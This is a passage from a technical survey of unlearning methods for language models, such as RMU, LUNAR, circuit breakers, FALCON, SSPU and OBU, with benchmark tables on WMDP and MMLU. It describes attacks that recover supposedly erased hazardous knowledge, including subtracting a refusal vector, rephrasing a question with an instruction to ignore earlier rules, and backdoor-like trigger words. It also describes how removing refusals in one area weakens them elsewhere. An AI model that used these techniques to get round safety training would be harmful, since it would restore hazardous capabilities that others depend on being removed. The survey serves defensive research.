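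The results below are for Zephyr-7B. The WMDP score is the average for biology and cybersecurity. Dang and colleagues found the truthfulness direction with a logistic probe trained on half of TruthfulQA's question-answer pairs. They tested the models on the other half and on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version. The TruthfulQA scores below are from the multiple-choice version.

| Training target | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct option | TruthfulQA, several correct options |
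|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| Add a random vector | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% | 55.9% |
| Add truthfulness | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 62.3% |
| Ablate a random vector | 50.2% | 57.7% | 38.6% | 55.6% |
| Ablate truthfulness | 32.9% | 52.0% | 26.1% | 40.0% |

Adding either vector brought WMDP accuracy close to chance, but only the truthfulness vector clearly changed the two TruthfulQA scores, raising each by 6 to 7 points. The pattern was the same in Mistral-7B. How the direction was found mattered little. With a plain difference of means instead of the probe, WMDP accuracy was 28.8% and the first TruthfulQA score was 43.9%.

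The word "ablation" is misleading here. With $c = 1$, the ablation target would be the projection defined earlier, which sets the component along $v$ to zero. But for truthfulness in Zephyr-7B, $c$ was 50, so the target's component is $-49\,(h_0 \cdot v)$, which is the original component reversed and made 49 times as long. This may be why ablating truthfulness lowered TruthfulQA scores so much. It also means the result doesn't show what removing the direction alone would do.

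The formula also explains why ablating a random vector barely unlearned anything. Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the component along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of the activation's length. Even multiplied by 50, this component is shorter than the activation itself, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same long distance. Unlearning should therefore increase with $c$, and it seems to. For each concept they ablated, Dang and colleagues also ran a random vector. If each random run used the same $c$ as its concept, WMDP accuracy fell from 52.1% at $c = 40$ to 50.2% at 50, 47.9% at 68 and 37.7% at 120.

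RMU sends all hazardous texts to one point, whereas addition moves every target by the same vector. A model that reached its addition targets exactly would therefore keep all the differences between hazardous texts at that layer, as it does when a vector is subtracted while the model runs. Dang and colleagues accept that both of their losses may only mask the knowledge. RMU can also use a concept direction. With the truthfulness vector in place of $u$, it lowered WMDP accuracy to 24.9%, further than addition did, but raised the first TruthfulQA score by only 0.5 points.

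The TruthfulQA questions aren't in the forget set, so a change in those scores means that training also shifted the model's behaviour on unrelated text. This happens with other concepts too. When Dang and colleagues added a direction from English to French, the share of everyday sentences that the model completed at least partly in French rose from 22% to 51%. A loss that preserves activations on Wikitext evidently doesn't preserve them on all text, and the learned gate is much less exact than GUARD-IT's.

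The method also works better in some models and layers than in others. Adding a random vector lowered Llama-3-8B's WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 34.0%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 64.4% to 58.8%. A direction for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 42.6%, so the choice of direction can affect forgetting. Later layers need a larger shift because activations grow longer with depth. In Zephyr-7B, $c$ was 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. Even with these larger values, a random vector caused less forgetting in later layers. Accuracy was 25.6% at layer 7, 29.9% at layer 15 and 47.9% at layer 30, and the gain in truthfulness had disappeared by layer 30.

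Dang and colleagues also tried addition with the truthfulness vector on MUSE's news articles. The score for answering questions about the articles (KnowMem) fell from 64.4 to 33.0, almost exactly the 33.1 that Turani and colleagues measured for a retrained model. The score for reciting them (VerbMem) fell from 57.6 to 10.0, well below the retrained model's 20.8. PrivLeak, which should be zero, went from −99.8 to 76.8, so the deletion had become detectable.

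### Why a random target has to stay the same

RMU draws its random vector once. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every training step, Zephyr-7B hardly unlearned anything. Its WMDP accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 26.5% with a fixed vector. The cosine similarity between the original and the trained activations on WMDP was 0.98 with changing vectors and 0.11 with a fixed one.

The reason is that the pushes cancel out. Let $\delta = h - h_0$ be the shift that the model has learned. If the vectors $u$ have length one and point in all directions equally often, their average is zero, and the expected forget loss is

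$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - c\,u \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2c\,\delta \cdot \mathbb{E}[u] + c^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + c^2$$

This is smallest when $\delta = 0$, so the best the model can do is not to change at all.

The cosine similarity of 0.11 also indicates roughly how large a successful shift is. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation and $k$ times as long, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{1 + k^2}$, which equals 0.11 for $k \approx 9$, so the added vector is about nine times as long as the original activation.

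One might worry that a random vector could point along some concept by accident and bring unwanted side effects. In a space with many dimensions this is unlikely. Dang and colleagues prove that the cosine between a fixed direction $v$ and a random vector in $d$ dimensions satisfies

$$P(|u \cdot v| \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

For $d = 4096$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the exponent is $-4095 \cdot 0.0025 / 2 = -5.12$, so the probability is at least 98.8%. The true probability is about 99.9%, since the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/64.

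The proof assumes that $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction, but the vector in the original RMU is not. Li and colleagues draw its entries between 0 and 1, so all of them are positive. Any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. A concept whose direction is close to that equal-entry vector would align with every vector drawn this way. Drawing the entries from a distribution centred on zero avoids the problem and has no drawback.

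### Steering the forget set towards "I cannot answer"

The most direct reversal of the technique that makes models comply with harmful requests is to move activations on the forget set towards refusal, and to train the model until it does this by itself. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, do so with a difference of means:

$$r = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{F}, \qquad \text{target for the forget set} = h_0 + r$$

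Here $\mu_F$ is the average activation on the forget set and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average on reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. Adding $r$ moves the first average exactly onto the second, so no scaling factor is necessary. The reference prompts can be harmful requests, which a chat model refuses, or questions about things that don't exist. For the second kind, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, and the models reply that they have no such information.

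LUNAR trains a single down-projection matrix, or three in its more robust version. This matrix is the last step of an MLP, so the task is to find a matrix $W$ that turns known inputs into known outputs. If the rows of $H$ are the inputs for all tokens in both sets and the rows of $A$ are the desired outputs (shifted for the forget set, unchanged for the retain set), the solution is

$$W = (H^{\top} H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^{\top} A$$

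where a small $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The cost of the inverse grows with the cube of the input's width, so Shen and colleagues use ordinary gradient training in practice.

They choose the layer by scoring the model's replies for each candidate layer. The score is the replies' similarity to desired ones, such as an apology for not having the information, minus their similarity to refusals on grounds of danger or ethics. Without the subtraction, a model steered with harmful requests might tell users that a question about a contract is dangerous.

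One of their two tests, PISTOL, is a data set of contracts between invented companies. When asked when one contract took effect, a Llama2-7B model retrained without that contract made up a date, as did most models from other unlearning methods. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date, and its reply correctly named the two companies in the contract.

Shen and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in a deviation score, for which lower is better:

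$$100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_F^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_R)^2}$$

ROUGE measures word overlap with the true answers on the forget set and the retain set. On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the best of five other methods scored 22.8, where lower is better. The model retrained without the forget set, which is the usual standard for unlearning, scored 34.1. Zero overlap on the forget set counts as perfect, so a model that guesses a date in the right format scores worse than one that refuses. The score therefore measures how well a method suppresses answers, not how closely it imitates the retrained model. On TOFU, LUNAR led by only 14.9 to 15.2, partly because its refusals repeat words from the question that also occur in the true answer. Its replies still resembled good refusals more closely than those of any other method.

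LUNAR also works on facts that a model learned in its original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. For the facts to be forgotten, word overlap with the true answers fell to zero in all three models tested. For other facts, it stayed at about 0.98 in Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B, and at 0.86 in Gemma-7B.

An attacker who knows $r$ could subtract it. On the PISTOL forget set, doing so raised the overlap to 0.16 in Qwen2-7B and left it at zero in the other two models. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training never reaching its target exactly, since a small error is enough to spoil a precise fact but not a general refusal. If so, the protection comes from imprecise training rather than the absence of the knowledge, because the shift is the same for every prompt, as with addition, and the target therefore keeps all the differences between prompts.

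Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, argue that an unlearned model should admit what it no longer knows. They tested nine methods, and all fell short. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, a model trained with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one trained to make the correct text less probable produced repeated tokens. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused often but still answered many of the WMDP biology questions correctly. According to Gu and colleagues, such training tends to tie the phrase to particular wordings, so it fails when someone rephrases the question.

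Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, fine-tunes a model already trained with RMU so that its activations on forgotten material align with a refusal vector. RMU makes the knowledge hard to reach, and ReVa then changes what the model says in its place. To test whether refusals hold, they ask each question and, if the model refuses, ask again. The score is the share of questions that the model refuses both times. ReVa scored highest, at nearly twice the second-best method, and also improved honesty on the retain set. The second question is only a mild follow-up, so the score describes what ordinary users would see, not how well the model would resist an attacker.

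Training a refusal direction into a model is risky because refusal, like any other concept, can spread beyond the forget set. Dang and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector made models refuse harmless requests as well, and that ablating it removed refusals of harmful ones. WMDP accuracy fell in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that score would notice neither effect. The retain set may be partly responsible, because Wikitext contains encyclopedia articles and no requests, so nothing in the loss trained the model to keep answering requests normally. A retain set for this kind of training should include both ordinary questions and harmful requests that the model should continue to refuse.

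### Turning activations away from where they were

A method can also do without a target and only require that activations move away from their original direction. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, work this way. On harmful text, the loss is

$$\max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big)$$

which falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. A second loss preserves activations on harmless conversations and on existing refusals. Training changes low-rank adapters, small matrices that add to the model's weights, and not the original weights themselves. The aim was to interrupt a model that had begun to produce harmful output, so the main tests measured how often jailbreaks succeeded and not how much the model still knew. The result resembles that of RMU with a fixed vector, which leaves activations nearly perpendicular to their original direction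 too.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, combine this idea with a more carefully chosen target. They look for the layer at which activations on the forget set and the retain set overlap least, so that changing one set disturbs the other as little as possible. Their measure is mutual information,

$$I(F; R) = H(F) + H(R) - H(F, R)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the activations are. Strictly speaking, mutual information describes how well one member of a pair predicts the other, and texts from the two sets have no natural pairing, so it serves here only as a rough guide to overlap. It does spare the developer from training a model for every candidate layer.

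For the target, FALCON takes a random vector $q$ and removes from it the directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ along which activations are strongest:

$$p = q - w \sum_{i=1}^{K} (q \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

With $w = 1$ it removes them completely. After scaling $p$ to length one, FALCON trains the model with a contrastive loss. Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity between the new activation and the target, and $s^-_j$ its similarity to the $j$-th activation from the frozen model. The loss is

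$$-\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply it responds to differences in similarity. With a single frozen activation and $\tau = 1$, the loss is 1.31 when the new activation still equals the old one and is perpendicular to the target. It falls to 0.31 when the new activation points along the target and is perpendicular to the old one.

This loss depends only on the angle between vectors, so making an activation longer does not reduce it. RMU seemed to work mainly by making activations longer, so if FALCON unlearns well, lengthening activations cannot be the only way to make knowledge inaccessible. FALCON changes the weights of one layer. When the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss conflict, it projects them so that they no longer oppose each other. Hu and colleagues report that models forget better with FALCON than with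 earlier methods, lose little of their other abilities, and strongly resist attempts to recover the knowledge.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also avoids the dominant directions, but does so by projecting the activation and not the target. Its variant of RMU has the forget loss

$$\lVert P h - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $P$ keeps only the minor components, the directions along which activations vary little. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2P(Ph - c\,u)$, which lies entirely within those directions. In ordinary RMU, the gradient is $2(h - c\,u)$ and includes large components along the dominant ones. The paper argues that changes along dominant directions are the easiest for later fine-tuning to reverse, so restricting the change to minor ones should make it last longer.

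### Training with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also supply the directions for this kind of training. *CRISP* makes the effect of clamping lasting by selecting features at several layers that are more active on the unwanted material than on a retain set, then training the model to keep them inactive when it reads the unwanted material. The SAE is needed only during training, so nobody can switch off the intervention by removing the SAE. In the clamping experiments by Farrell and colleagues, deleting a feature had no noticeable effect. Training many features at several layers to be inactive is a stronger intervention than deleting a single one, but an inactive feature doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge is gone.

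Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use SAE features to decide both where activations should go and how the weights may change. Their method, SSPU, ranks features by how strongly they respond to the forget set. The directions of the highest-ranked features span a "relevant" subspace, and those of the lowest-ranked features an "irrelevant" one. Let the columns of $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span each subspace. The target is a random vector $q$ projected onto the irrelevant subspace and scaled to length $\gamma$:

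$$\gamma\, \frac{U_{\text{irr}} U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} q}{\lVert U_{\text{irr}} U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} q \rVert}$$

The forget and retain losses are otherwise those of RMU. A third loss penalises any change to a weight matrix $W$ that falls outside the relevant subspace, where $W_0$ is the original matrix:

$$\lVert (I - U_{\text{rel}} U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})(W - W_0) \rVert^2$$

Wang and colleagues applied SSPU to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, with WMDP's cybersecurity material as the forget set. Training changed the up-projections, the first weight matrices of the MLPs, in layers 1 to 3. They chose these early layers because, when they steered along SAE features at six depths, accuracy dropped most at layer 3. For comparison, they trained the same weights with RMU and also steered the original model along a single cybersecurity feature.

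| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Steering along one SAE feature | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

With 1,987 questions, a model that guesses would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about one point. SSPU's result is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while RMU's is about two standard errors above it. The steering baseline is weak because it perturbs activations on every input, unlike the gated clamping of Muhamed and colleagues.

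SSPU may not work for the reason its design suggests. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to everything relevant, but they build the two subspaces separately, and SAE directions need not be perpendicular to one another. Their published algorithm also draws a new $q$ for every batch. If the draws average to zero, the calculation for changing random vectors applies here too, except that the target doesn't include $h_0$. The expected loss is $\lVert h \rVert^2 + \gamma^2$, which is smallest when the activation itself is zero. Training would then tend to shrink activations on the forget set rather than move them into the irrelevant subspace. Keeping one $q$ throughout training would show whether the choice of subspace contributes anything.

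Wang and colleagues also reworded each cybersecurity question as a hypothetical case, as a role-play, with an instruction to ignore all earlier rules, and as part of a short story. SSPU scored at most 25% on each version. Steering along the SAE feature scored between 33% and 42%, higher than its 29.9% on the original wording and sometimes higher than the unmodified model's score on that wording. They report that SSPU's advantage was 13.59 points over steering and 2.83 points over RMU. The small gap between SSPU and RMU suggests that most of the resistance to rewording comes from training the shift into the weights, and little from the SAE. However, the rewordings follow fixed patterns and nobody adapted them to the trained models, so they are a milder test than a determined attack.

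## Damage to other knowledge and to safe behaviour

An erasure can remove its target and still make the model worse. Gates, retain losses and projections limit the damage, but each mainly protects the kind of text its developers chose. Some damage still occurs because related concepts share directions with the target, and because the texts that define the target also contain words that appear in harmless questions.

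### Shared directions

Suppose the target concept has the direction $t = (1, 0)$ and a neighbouring concept has $n = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Projecting out the target turns the neighbour into

$$n - (n \cdot t)\,t = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

The projection removes 36% of the squared length of $n$, which falls from 1 to 0.64. The share removed is the square of the cosine between $n$ and $t$, so it would be 1% for a cosine of 0.1 and 81% for 0.9. Subtraction can do more harm. For example, subtracting $1.2\,t$ from $n$ gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which is as long as $n$ but has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with it.

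For two random directions, whose cosine is about 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the share is only about 0.02%. Projection along a single direction should therefore leave unrelated concepts almost unchanged. Fine-tuning changes much more than one direction, and its effects spread further. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tested this spread with 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, taking ten sets from each of ten subject areas and unlearning each set separately. One method was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and does nothing to protect other knowledge. It increased the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same area and 2.4-fold on passages from other areas. Two gentler methods did much less damage, but it was still greatest on the forgotten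 passages and smallest on other areas. None of the three methods acts on activations directly.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did more damage to retained examples whose activations were closer to those of the forget set, so its method trains on those examples more often. *GONE* (2026) found a 10% gap in the probability of the right answer between the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and those least similar.

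These are correlations. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested for causation by training six small models on the same Wikipedia articles. For part of the training, biology articles could change only a small set of weights in each layer, and they switched those weights off for a sample of other articles. The longer they did this, the less the activations for biology overlapped with those for other subjects. They then unlearned biology from all six models.

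At the same level of forgetting, damage to other subjects was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one, with both representation misdirection (RMU) and a form of gradient ascent. It was only 1.3 times smaller with a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values. The special training may have changed more than the overlap, but the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so overlap is very likely one of the causes of the damage.

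Some loss near the target is legitimate, because a model retrained without the forget set may also do worse on similar examples, having seen fewer of them. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore counts a loss as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it.

### Harmless uses of the same concept

The overlap is especially hard to avoid when the wanted and unwanted knowledge belong to the same concept. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Botox, which treats migraines but could also be misused as a weapon.

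Kale and Harris built the ConceptGuard benchmark around such cases. They took unsafe GPT-3.5 answers from an existing dataset, sorted them into 68 concepts such as cybersecurity and disinformation, and had GPT-5 write a matching harmless question and answer for each. One of the 2,583 pairs matches a request for a script that steals user data with a question about protecting such data. They fine-tuned models on both halves, then made them unlearn the harmful half, using the harmless half as the retain set. GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, each from 0 to 1, and contextual separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness.

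These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO and UNDIAL both train the model to make the harmful answers less probable.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
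| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU achieved the most separation of the four unlearning methods, but only half as much as the model that had never seen the harmful half. Ordinary refusal training also beat all four, but it trained the model to refuse the same prompts, and nobody tested whether that model could still produce the harmful content. RMU seems to work better in larger models, since its separation rose from 0.26 in a Qwen model with three billion parameters to 0.53 in one with 32 billion.

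Which concepts a method could separate depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, and among the three worst for all four in Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for a concept in one model will work for it in another.

Kale and Harris used shared settings without tuning them for each model, so better-tuned methods might score higher. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a model could partly separate the benchmark's two halves by style, which would make it easier than real use. The benchmark also leaves out subjects such as bioterrorism, where even a request for information may be harmful.

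### Restricting the edit to what harmless questions don't use

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to separate the two uses geometrically. The method, OBU, records the inputs $h_1, \dots, h_N$ that a weight matrix $W$ receives for every token of a set of harmless questions, and computes

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^{\top}$$

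The eigenvectors of $K$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that harmless questions use most. OBU collects enough of them in a matrix $V$ to account for, say, 95% of the inputs' average squared length, and lets an edit $\Delta W$ act only on what is left:

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

If an input $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $(I - VV^{\top})h = 0$ and the matrix's output doesn't change. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5%, and training can make $\Delta W$ large there.

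Protecting the neighbour also limits how much of the target the edit can remove. In the two-vector example, protecting $n$ restricts the edit to the part of the target perpendicular to $n$, which is $t - 0.6\,n = (0.64, -0.48)$. The neighbour now loses nothing, but the edit cannot remove 36% of the target's squared length.

Ronchetti took the harmless questions from ConceptGuard and edited attention output matrices in the last quarter of each model's layers, where the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. One version finds $\Delta W$ by gradient ascent on 800 passages about attacking computer systems. The results below are for that version with 95% protection, tested on 519 held-out pairs.

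| Model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% to 3.9% | 100% to 100% | 49.3% to 48.0% | 73.9% to 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% to 23.3% | 100% to 100% | 41.1% to 40.6% | 57.1% to 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% to 66.9% | 99.6% to 99.8% | 38.4% to 28.1% | 52.4% to 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% to 99.6% | 100% to 100% | 42.7% to 42.1% | 58.0% to 58.2% |

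The edit made Qwen more likely to refuse, but the model could still answer nearly all the WMDP questions it had answered correctly before, so the result is not the clean separation it appears to be. SmolLM3 almost never refused before the edit and didn't start to afterwards, so the edit probably strengthens an existing tendency to refuse. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost 20 points on MMLU.

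The column for harmless questions measures whether the model complied, not whether it answered correctly. Granite's score in that column rose slightly while its general knowledge collapsed. Ronchetti also reports no loss of compliance for a control trained without the projection, so this measure can't show what the projection protected.

A second version needs no training and sets $\Delta W = -W P$, where $P$ projects onto the main directions of hazardous text. At the same level of protection, it lowered Granite's WMDP score to 31.5% and its MMLU score to 41.1%. It also reduced Gemma's separation between harmful and harmless questions instead of increasing it.

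OBU's refusals also weaken when a harmless question and answer come before the harmful request. Adding one such exchange raised the trained Qwen model's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%, although the original model's also rose, from 17.9% to 37.4%. Fine-tuning for 100 steps didn't restore the lost WMDP accuracy, but only about one point had been lost.

### When a single word breaks the model

RMU's forget loss shifts the model's activations on every token of a hazardous text, even common words like "the" and "patient". The retain loss counteracts this shift for words that occur often in Wikipedia articles, but it has little effect on technical terms that rarely occur there. The model may therefore learn to shift its activations whenever such a term appears, whatever the question is about.

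Most evaluations would miss this damage. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used a forget set and a retain set of test questions. In popular benchmarks, these two sets are largely unrelated. They showed that even loose links between forget and retain questions can make an unlearned model fail.

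Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, measured the effect with MMLU questions in which they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set. A question about a damaged facial nerve, for example, kept its correct answer but offered the virus as an alternative. This should make the question easier if anything, and the original Zephyr-7B did score slightly higher. The unlearned models did not:

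| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the term | MMLU with the term, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| RMU with a target scaled to each activation | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| Adding a random vector | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| Making forget-set answers less probable (NPO) | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
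| Preferring "I don't know" (DPO) | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The misdirection methods lost around 8 to 13 points because of one irrelevant term, and the DPO model fell to chance level. Ordinary MMLU scores did not show these drops.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger word makes the model produce a chosen output. In unlearning, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, its characteristic terms become triggers, and the shifted activation is the output. Two-word phrases did more damage the more closely they matched the content of their source document, which supports the comparison. Longer shifts also made RMU more fragile, which is a reason to unlearn at early layers, where a shorter shift is enough.

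They also conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Evidence for this has to come from attempts to recover the knowledge. The broken answers aren't enough, because a model could lose its knowledge of virology and still give broken answers when a prompt names a virus.

Their remedy treats the retain loss as a defence against the backdoor. It adds a small random vector $\delta$, drawn anew each time, to the frozen model's activation $h_0$ on harmless text. For RMU the retain loss becomes

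$$\lVert h - (h_0 + \delta) \rVert^2$$

With the noise, RMU recovered 5 of the 12.5 points separating it from the original model on the altered questions, and its two variants recovered most of their losses. MMLU accuracy changed by at most about half a point for the misdirection methods. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, gave less reliable improvements than the noise.

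It is less clear why the noise helps RMU. The noise averages out, as RMU's random target does when it changes at every step, so the expected loss is still smallest at $h = h_0$. The noise therefore changes the course of training but not its goal. Perhaps noisier updates make it harder for the model to tie the shift to single words. The accompanying theorem offers limited reassurance, because it shows that the noise cancels a term's effect with probability at most one half.

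The noise remedy has drawbacks. It raised WMDP accuracy by one to two points for the misdirection methods, and the models relearned hazardous knowledge faster. These methods also gained little from it when the inserted text was a phrase of several words instead of one term, so a developer who uses the noise should test phrases as well as single words.

### Refusals outside the target area

Safe behaviour can spread or disappear in the same way as knowledge. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to make two chat models stop refusing in one area only, as a security firm might want for its own work. They collected each model's refusals to prompts about cybersecurity, or about a broader category they call safety, and used NPO to make those refusals less probable. They then measured refusals in seven areas. The refusal rates for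 Mistral-7B were:

| Area of the prompts | Original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Medical and legal advice | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
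| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Unlearning safety refusals lowered cybersecurity refusals even more than safety refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, cybersecurity refusals fell from 93% to 13%. Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, the term for when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They measured only refusals, so the results show a loss of caution but not generally malicious behaviour.

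Adding harmless requests and examples of refusals from the other areas to the training repaired part of the damage. In Mistral, this fully restored cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. In Qwen, it restored cybersecurity refusals only to 55%.

To see whether the spread was predictable, Mushtaq and colleagues recorded the original model's activations on 200 prompts from each area. They used the last token in layer 5, where they expected the activations to determine whether the model refuses. Their concept vector for an area is the direction along which activations on its prompts vary most. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to activations on safety prompts, and the safety vector overlapped broadly with every other area. Refusals followed the same pattern, as unlearning cybersecurity mainly affected safety and unlearning safety affected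 nearly every area.

The pattern fits the account of shared directions, but it is based on only two concept vectors. Toxicity is an exception, since refusals in that category barely fell in Mistral despite the overlap. Similarity between concept vectors can therefore help researchers decide where to look for damage, but low similarity does not justify skipping the test.

Steering while a model runs carries a similar risk, because pushing activations towards a concept unrelated to safety can also weaken refusals.

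### What to measure before and after an erasure

Each measurement needs a score from the original model with the same prompts and settings. For neighbouring subjects, it makes sense to choose test questions by how close their activations are to those of the forget set, and to report the closest ones separately, since an average over all subjects would understate the damage. For WMDP, MMLU's questions on college biology and computer security are a natural start. Inserting terms and phrases from the forget set into the same questions would test for accidental triggers.

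A developer can also estimate the damage before unlearning. Su and colleagues trained simple predictors on features of the forget set and the test set, such as the distance between them and differences in their vocabulary. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best predictor explained 82% of the variation in relative damage on subject areas left out of its training. On a further area kept aside throughout, the best predictor explained 71%. These estimates are accurate enough to compare candidate forget sets, but the developer still needs to test the model after unlearning.

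Harmless uses of the target call for paired questions, as in ConceptGuard, with answers graded for correctness. Counting compliance alone would have passed Granite.

Evaluating fluency requires both measuring perplexity and reading complete answers. Multiple-choice tests can't detect repeated words or invented facts in longer answers, and perplexity can overstate the loss of knowledge. For example, in Su and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs, perplexity on other subject areas more than doubled, but accuracy on questions about them fell by only 2.9 points.

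Evaluations should measure refusals separately in each area, using both harmful requests that the model should still decline and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. A good MMLU score doesn't show that refusals are intact. Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions of a model that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects, yet Mistral's refusals of bias-related requests still fell by more than half.

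## Testing for the concept in outputs, activations and weights

A model can keep all its other abilities and still contain the knowledge that an erasure was supposed to remove. Tests for that knowledge differ in how much a pass rules out. If the model fails to answer a set of questions, it has suppressed the answers to those questions, but perhaps nothing more. If probes also find nothing in its activations, probes of that kind can't read the concept there. If perturbing the activations doesn't bring the answers back either, the suppression is at least not a simple shift that one perturbation can undo. Finding that the weights that store the concept have changed comes closest to showing removal, but nobody can find all of those weights. Each test can wrongly pass a model that still has the knowledge, or wrongly flag one that has lost it or never had it.

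### Answers in other words and other languages

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but they only test whether a model picks the right option. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that a model can fail every such question while its activations still contain enough information to write out the answers. A model can also answer correctly by guessing or by ruling out implausible options. The total score is therefore more informative than any single answer, and it should be compared with the score of a model that never learned the material.

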